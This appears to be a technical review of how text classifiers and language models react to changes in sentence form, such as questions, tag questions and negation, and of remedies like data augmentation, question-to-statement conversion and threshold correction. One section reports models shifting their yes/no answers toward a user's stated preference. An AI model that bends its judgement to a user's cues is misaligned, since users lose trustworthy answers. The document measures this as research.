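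Even plain questions produced a bias towards answering "no". Huang and colleagues asked about the same act with opposite words, such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?", and measured how much the implied judgement differed. Half the difference, with a minus sign to show a preference for "no", averaged −0.11 across all models and languages, and every combination showed this preference. A model would have a bias of this size if it called an act wrong in 60% of its answers to the first question and, by answering "no", in 82% of its answers to the second. Averaging the two gives 71%, while a score based on only one of the questions would include the bias.

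### Tag questions across 106 models

A tag such as "right?" or "maybe?" indicates what the speaker thinks the answer is and how sure they are. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested the effect of such tags on 106 language models, using 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. The models could reply only "yes" or "no".

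The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers. In the second row, the prompt names both options before asking the question. In the tagged versions, the question becomes a statement, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?"

| Question | Without a tag | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, with both options named | 31 | 29 | 59 |
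| Should I go with Luna? | 71 | 54 | 75 |

The models agreed more often with the tentative tag than with the confident one in every version, by 21 to 30 points on average, and nearly all the models individually showed this difference. The effect of "right?" compared with a plain question was much less consistent, lowering agreement by 7.1 points in the first version, 1.4 in the second and 17.0 in the third.

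In the first version, adding "right?" tended to lower agreement more in newer models than in older ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed 4 points more often with the tag than without it, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But in the "Should I go with Luna?" version, release order did not predict the effect, because older models also agreed less often with the tag. Whether newer models appear more resistant to leading questions can therefore depend on which version a researcher uses.

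The resistance depends on the form of the request. When the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points compared with the plain question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The statement makes the user's preference at least as clear as the tag does, so models that consistently discounted that preference would have resisted both.

### When a changed answer is an error

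Some of these changes are reasonable. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be better?", and a person could say yes to that for both names. Many models appear to have done so. If a model says yes to 68% of such questions on average across the two options, the two percentages add up to 136, so it must say yes to both options at least 36% of the time. Agreeing to either name is also sensible for "Should I go with Luna?" if both are good enough.

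When the text determines the label, however, a change in the answer caused by the tag is an error. If a developer puts every incoming message into the template "This message is a complaint, right?", the tag is the same for every message, so it contains no information about any of them. As with the toxicity detector in the first section, AUROC might not reveal the error.

However, a user's own tag can be informative. Someone who writes "This is a complaint, right?" about one message may know the sender, so a small increase in the probability of "yes" could be justified. The increase should be smaller when the text already makes the answer clear. Parikh's test does not measure this, because its questions have no correct answers and a "no" may also mean that the model declined to choose.

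Developers can avoid the ambiguity of "yes" as an answer to a negative question by listing full statements as the options, such as "The message is a complaint" and "The message is not a complaint". In Huang and colleagues' experiment, unlike answers of "yes" and "no", answers given by choosing a statement did not drift away from the accompanying sentence after a negative question. But the models still slightly preferred the option listed second and, after plain questions, the statement containing the word used in the question. Reversing the order of the options corrects only the preference for the second option, so a developer also has to ask the question with the opposite word.

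## Training and preprocessing methods that reduce the drop

Developers can make a classifier more robust to a new sentence form by changing its training data, its input or its decision threshold. A classifier that improves on questions may get worse on statements, so a fair test measures performance on both forms before and after the change.

### Adding rewritten sentences

BERT models trained on MultiNLI tend to predict entailment on HANS whenever the two sentences share all their words. This may be because pretraining did not teach BERT the necessary grammar, or because BERT learned the grammar but did not learn to apply it to this task, since few MultiNLI examples require it. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested these explanations by adding a few examples of one construction to the training data. The added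 examples should improve results on other constructions if BERT already has the grammar, but should help little with them if it does not.

Their most effective method had four steps:

1. Find hypotheses in MultiNLI with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos".
2. Swap the subject and object, which gives "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".
3. Discard the original premise. Use the unswapped sentence as the new premise and the swapped one as its hypothesis, with the label neutral.
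4. Add 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the MultiNLI training data and fine-tune BERT on the whole set.

Min and colleagues trained 15 models with each number of added pairs and compared them with 100 models trained on MultiNLI alone. Even the largest number of added pairs was less than half a per cent of the training data. Some of the automatic labels were wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" usually does entail "The seller met the buyer".

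Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84% throughout. On HANS pairs with complete word overlap but no entailment, accuracy rose from 28% to 46% with 101 added pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. The next table compares models trained without added pairs and models trained with 1,215. The average in the table weights entailed and non-entailed pairs equally.

| HANS pairs | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
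|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 → 100 | no such pairs | – |
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 → 87.5 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 73.5 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 → 40 |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | 52 → 54 |
| Hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | 56 → 57.5 |

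The added pairs did not target prepositional phrases or relative clauses, so the gains on examples with those structures support the view that BERT already represented some of the grammar but did not use it. However, accuracy fell on entailed pairs. When the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, accuracy fell 14 points on entailed pairs and rose 18 points on non-entailed pairs, which suggests that the models mainly became less likely to predict entailment there. Both changes were small when the hypothesis was a grammatical unit of the premise. The drop on entailed pairs did not show up in MultiNLI accuracy.

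The models did worse on passives overall. After the additional training, they predicted entailment for 67% of the passive premises that entail their hypothesis and 87% of those that do not. One possible reason is that every added pair reverses the order of the two nouns and has the label neutral. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but the nouns are again in reverse order, so a model that relies on noun order would not predict entailment. Noun order cannot explain all the results, because the models also improved on pairs such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" with "The banker called the tourists", where the nouns keep their order.

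When 1,215 passive pairs but no swapped ones were added to the training data, accuracy on non-entailed passives was still 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to consider word order only when "by" is present, because the word marks a passive so clearly.

A mixture of swapped and passive pairs reduced accuracy on entailed pairs much less. With 405 pairs of both kinds combined, accuracy on complete-overlap pairs was 64% without entailment and 92% with it, averaging 78%. The same number of swapped pairs alone gave 71% and 77%, averaging 74%. Min and colleagues judge swapping alone to be more effective, but only on the basis of the non-entailed pairs. The mixture may work better overall because it includes passive pairs in which the nouns change places and the entailment holds. However, only five models were trained on it, so the difference is uncertain.

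Some methods improve HANS scores without adding sentences to the training data. In a comparison that Min and colleagues compiled from other papers, giving more weight to difficult training examples worked best. It raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 57% to 74%, while the swapped pairs raised it to between 60% and 63%. Accuracy on entailed pairs with complete overlap fell to 77%, the same as with 405 or 1,215 swapped pairs.

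A language model could rewrite sentences more naturally than these automatic rules, which produced results like "A lot of noise made the carriage". Developers would still have to check the labels. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write hate-speech test cases, their filter rejected about a fifth of them.

### Training on functional tests

A developer whose detector fails HateCheck might want to train it on HateCheck's cases, but it is then hard to tell whether the detector has learned to handle a form or only the test's templates. Suppose a random half of the cases goes into training. If a test sentence comes from a template that HateCheck uses for seven groups, there is about a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶) that at least one of the other six versions is in the training data. A high score would then be weak evidence that the detector can handle new sentences.

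Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, addressed this by withholding whole categories of cases from training. They first fine-tuned BERT on one of two collections of labelled tweets and then on part of HateCheck, using four ways of splitting the cases:

- **Random:** half the cases go into training, so every kind of case appears there.
- **One test withheld:** all cases from one of the 29 tests are absent from training. They repeated this for each test.
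- **One group withheld:** all cases about one group, such as women, are absent. They repeated this for each of the seven groups.
- **One class withheld:** a whole class of related tests is absent. They repeated this for each of the 11 classes.

The last split is stricter than withholding a single test. HateCheck groups its question test with its opinion test in one class and its two negation tests in another. If only the question test is withheld, the detector can still learn from similar sentences phrased as opinions.

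Accuracy improved greatly with the random split. It also improved significantly on withheld groups and withheld tests, more so on groups. It fell slightly on withheld classes, but not significantly in statistical terms. The training therefore helped with forms related to those in the training data but not with different kinds of forms.

Macro-F1 on the original tweets fell significantly after training on HateCheck. Luz de Araujo and Roth attribute this to overfitting to HateCheck and to the difference between its sentences and real tweets. The order of training may also matter. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on HateCheck last and without any tweets, whereas Min and colleagues mixed their new pairs into the original data and saw no loss on MultiNLI. Training the same detector on the same HateCheck cases both ways would allow a direct comparison.

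Training a classifier on a test can teach it a new shortcut. HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, but no matching harmless ones. One detector rated a harmless tweet with this spacing, which asked for a scholarship, 98% likely to be harmless before training on HateCheck and about 1% likely afterwards. HateCheck's question test likewise contains only hateful questions, so training on it could teach a detector that questions are usually hateful. Developers should add harmless questions as well.

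With a prompted classifier, the developer can describe the desired behaviour instead of training on examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, wrote an instruction, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer", for each test in HateCheck and three other suites. They added these instructions to the prompts of seven language models, all old by current standards. To check whether the benefit extended beyond the listed behaviours, they also removed the instruction that applied to each test case, or all the instructions from its class.

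The instructions lowered average performance for models with up to 780 million parameters and raised it for those with at least 3 billion. Some improvements in the larger models extended to behaviours whose instructions were missing. No model improved on all five tasks, but GPT-3.5 improved on four. Asking the models to state which instruction applied, and why, before answering usually made their answers worse.

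### Turning questions into statements

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and converts the input text into a form like that of the classifier's training data. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) developed QA2D, which combines a question and its answer into one statement. They developed it to create NLI training data, but a developer could use the same conversion before classification.

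One of their examples is the question "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's". The conversion involves these changes:

1. Remove "does" and restore the verb's ending, so that "go" becomes "goes".
2. Work out which verb "where" belongs to. Here it is "go", not "buy".
3. Put the answer in the corresponding position and add a suitable preposition, in this case "to".

The result is "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries." If the converter attached "where" to "buy", it could produce "Jim goes to buy groceries at Trader Joe's", which is close in meaning but specifies where Jim buys groceries rather than where he goes.

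Demszky and colleagues built one converter from grammatical rules and another from a neural network trained mainly on questions about Wikipedia articles. On five sets of questions, the rules matched a human writer's sentence exactly 30% to 54% of the time, and the network did so 44% to 57% of the time. These figures underestimate the quality because several statements can be correct for the same question. Human raters gave both converters at least 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, where 4 means that any missing words do not affect the meaning.

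Some errors changed the meaning. Given the question "When did Johnson crash into the wall?" and the answer "halfway through the race", the neural network produced "Johnson shot into the wall halfway through the race." Other errors, such as "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", which the rules produced, were harmless for most classifiers.

Converting yes/no questions into statements carries a different risk. "Does the clinic treat children?" with the answer "No" has to become "The clinic does not treat children", because leaving out "not" reverses the meaning. An unanswered question has no equivalent statement. Converting "Does the clinic treat children?" into "The clinic treats children" keeps the topic but adds a claim the speaker did not make. In toxicity detection, the same conversion could turn a question whose label people dispute into a plainly hateful statement.

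### Statements made from legal testimony

In *Aspect Classification for Legal Depositions*, Chakravarty, Chekuri and colleagues (2020) tested conversion on pretrial testimony, in which lawyers question a witness. They labelled 9,247 question-answer pairs with 12 topics, such as the accident or the witness's background. A rule-based converter turned each pair into one or more statements. For example, the question "Were you able to do physical exercises before the accident?" and an answer beginning "Yes" became "I was able to do physical exercises before the accident."

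They trained and tested three kinds of classifier on each version of the text. The table gives F1 scores.

| Input | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Answer only | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Question and answer | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Machine-written statements | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Question, answer and machine-written statements | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

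Conversion raised BERT's score by 0.08 compared with using the question and answer as written, but it slightly lowered the other two classifiers' scores. Each classifier was trained and tested on the same form, so the experiment shows which form was easiest to classify, but not how much conversion would help a classifier trained on ordinary statements and then used on questions.

Chakravarty and colleagues also had people write the statements. BERT scored 0.95 when trained and tested on human-written statements, but only 0.82 when trained on human-written statements and tested on machine-written ones. Training on machine-written statements, or on both kinds, raised this only to 0.83, so changing the training data did little to compensate for poor conversions at test time.

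Even a perfect converter might not reach 0.95, because the human writers sometimes added context. In one case, the human writer stated that the witness left a named organisation because of a difference of opinion, while the program produced only "i did leave there due to difference of opinion". If the name came from earlier in the testimony, a program that converts one pair at a time could not have included it.

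### How often conversion fails

A September 2026 converter that turns questions and answers into statements works very well on some inputs but poorly on others. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) built it for *How Correct Is Your Answer?* to help compare a model's answers with reference answers. They fine-tuned a small language model on 8,800 questions, answers and matching statements, all written by a larger model. Human reviewers then checked 1,353 of the generated statements.

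| Type of question | Grammar error, meaning kept | Meaning changed | Failed conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 3.0% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Question after one or more sentences of context | 3.6% | 9.6% | 32.9% |
| Sentence to complete | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fill in the blank | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two types are almost statements already, so their low error rates matter little to a developer who needs to convert questions. Of all the checked statements, 90% were correct, but 11.1% of short questions and 42.5% of questions with context had an error more serious than a grammatical one. Most failed conversions repeated the question and answer almost word for word. These conversions usually keep the information, but they leave the classifier with the unfamiliar form that the conversion was supposed to remove.

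*Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) reports similar trouble with long or grammatically complex questions. Its converter often left the answer out, so the researchers appended the answer to any statement that contained fewer than half of the answer's tokens. This fix would repair "Jim goes to buy groceries", although the result would be ungrammatical. It would miss the error about Johnson, because that statement contains the whole answer and changes a different word.

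Whether conversion is worthwhile depends on how well the classifier handles the original questions. Suppose it is right on 90% of correctly converted texts and 50% of badly converted ones. With a conversion error rate of e, its accuracy is

0.9(1 − e) + 0.5e

For short questions, e is 0.111 and accuracy after conversion is about 86%. For questions with context, e is 0.425 and accuracy is 73%. If the classifier already scores 80% on both kinds without conversion, converting raises accuracy on short questions and lowers it on questions with context, so a developer could convert only the short ones.

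### Training on a related task first

Intermediate training adds a step between pretraining and the final task. Dimitriadis and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Artificial fine-tuning tasks for yes/no question answering*, used it to improve performance on BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions about passages. They created three artificial tasks from existing datasets:

- **Checking an answer:** given a question and a passage with some words marked, decide whether the marked words are the answer.
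- **Comparing sentiment:** given two sentences that are either both positive or both negative, decide which of these is the case.
- **Checking a simplification:** given two sentences, decide whether the second is a valid simplification of the first. In the invalid examples, the second sentence is a copy of the first with a noun phrase missing.

Three models were fine-tuned first on 8,000 to 10,000 examples of one task and then on BoolQ's training questions. The results are accuracies averaged over five runs, and the ranges cover different tasks and datasets.

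| Model | BoolQ training only | With intermediate training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 70.8–72.1 |
| ALBERT | 71.9 | 72.0–73.6 |
| RoBERTa | 79.2 | 79.5–80.5 |

The gains were consistent but small, between 0.1 and 2.6 points. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped much more, raising accuracy by 9.7 points without intermediate training. A vote among three RoBERTa models, each with a different intermediate task, reached 81.1%. Voting often helps even when models are trained the same way, so the different tasks may not account for all of this gain.

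The improvement probably did not come from practice with question grammar. BERT and RoBERTa did best after intermediate training on sentiment comparison, which uses examples from reviews and does not ask about a passage. The models may instead have learned to compare two texts, which BoolQ also requires. These results are therefore weak evidence that intermediate training helps with changes in sentence form. All the models also trained on BoolQ questions, so none of them faced an unfamiliar form at test time.

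### A separate threshold for questions

Some failures can be fixed without retraining. The hypothetical toxicity detector from the first section subtracted 2.20 from the log-odds of toxicity for every question because 10% of its training questions were toxic, compared with 50% of its training statements.

If the words carry the same evidence on both platforms, the developer can correct the score s for a question with

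s′ = s − ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(q/(1 − q))

Here p is the share of toxic questions in the training data and q is their share on the new platform. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the correction raises the example question's log-odds from −0.70 to 1.50 and its toxicity score from 33% to 82%. It does not change the scores for statements.

The developer needs labelled questions to estimate q, but not many. If 50 of 100 randomly chosen questions are toxic, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. An error of that size changes the log-odds by at most about 0.4, much less than the original error of 2.20. Unlabelled questions alone may not be enough, because if the detector flags few questions, it could be missing toxic ones or there could be few to find.

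This correction does not change how a classifier ranks the questions, so it cannot fix a bad ranking. It also cannot help a classifier whose scores are unaffected by "not", because those scores contain no information about which sentences are negated. But a new threshold could help a truth probe whose scores all shift in a chat but stay in the same order.

### A protocol for testing a classifier

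The weaknesses of individual experiments suggest a more complete test. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier trained on statements also works on questions, negations and commands could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the correct labels.** For each form, state whether the label stays the same, reverses or no longer applies. If none applies, give the classifier a way to abstain or leave the case out of the accuracy score.
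2. **Write matched sentences.** Express each content in every form, using many different templates as well as natural sentences. Include both labels in each form where possible, so that form alone does not reveal the label. Have several people check the labels without seeing the intended ones.
3. **Keep related cases together.** If some rewrites are for training, put all versions of a template on the same side of the split. Also withhold at least one whole class of forms to test whether the improvement extends beyond the forms in training.
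4. **Train several models.** Use about ten random seeds and report each result as well as the average. For a prompted classifier, vary the wording of the question instead.
5. **Train a comparison model on the new form.** Give it the same amount of data as the original model, and test both on the same sentences. If the comparison model also does badly, the new form may be harder or its labels unclear.
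6. **Report each form separately.** Give accuracy for each label, AUROC and the share of pairs in which the classifier is right on both sentences. Repeat the original in-distribution test after any remedy.

Matched sentences also reduce the number of test cases needed to measure the drop. If a classifier is right on 80% of statements and 75% of questions, a developer using separate sets of sentences needs about 530 of each form to measure the 5-point difference with a margin of error of 5 points. With matched sentences, about 300 pairs are enough if the classifier gets exactly one of the two sentences right in 20% of pairs. Both figures assume that cases are independent, but sentences from the same template are not.

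The pattern of results can help a developer choose a remedy:

| Result on the new form | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC, low accuracy | the threshold is wrong for this form | a separate threshold |
| AUROC near 0 on negated sentences, near 1 on affirmative ones | the classifier ignores negation | training pairs with and without negation, covering both labels |
| Low AUROC, but the comparison model does well | the classifier has not learned to use the relevant information | training examples in the new form, mixed with the old data |
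| Low scores for the comparison model too | the form is harder, or its labels are unclear | checking the labels with people |
| Large differences between random seeds | the training data allow several rules | more varied training sentences, and choosing a model by its score on the new form |

If a developer uses the last method to choose a model, the final test needs sentences that were not used to make that choice. Otherwise the model's score will be too high, because it may have been chosen partly through luck on those sentences.
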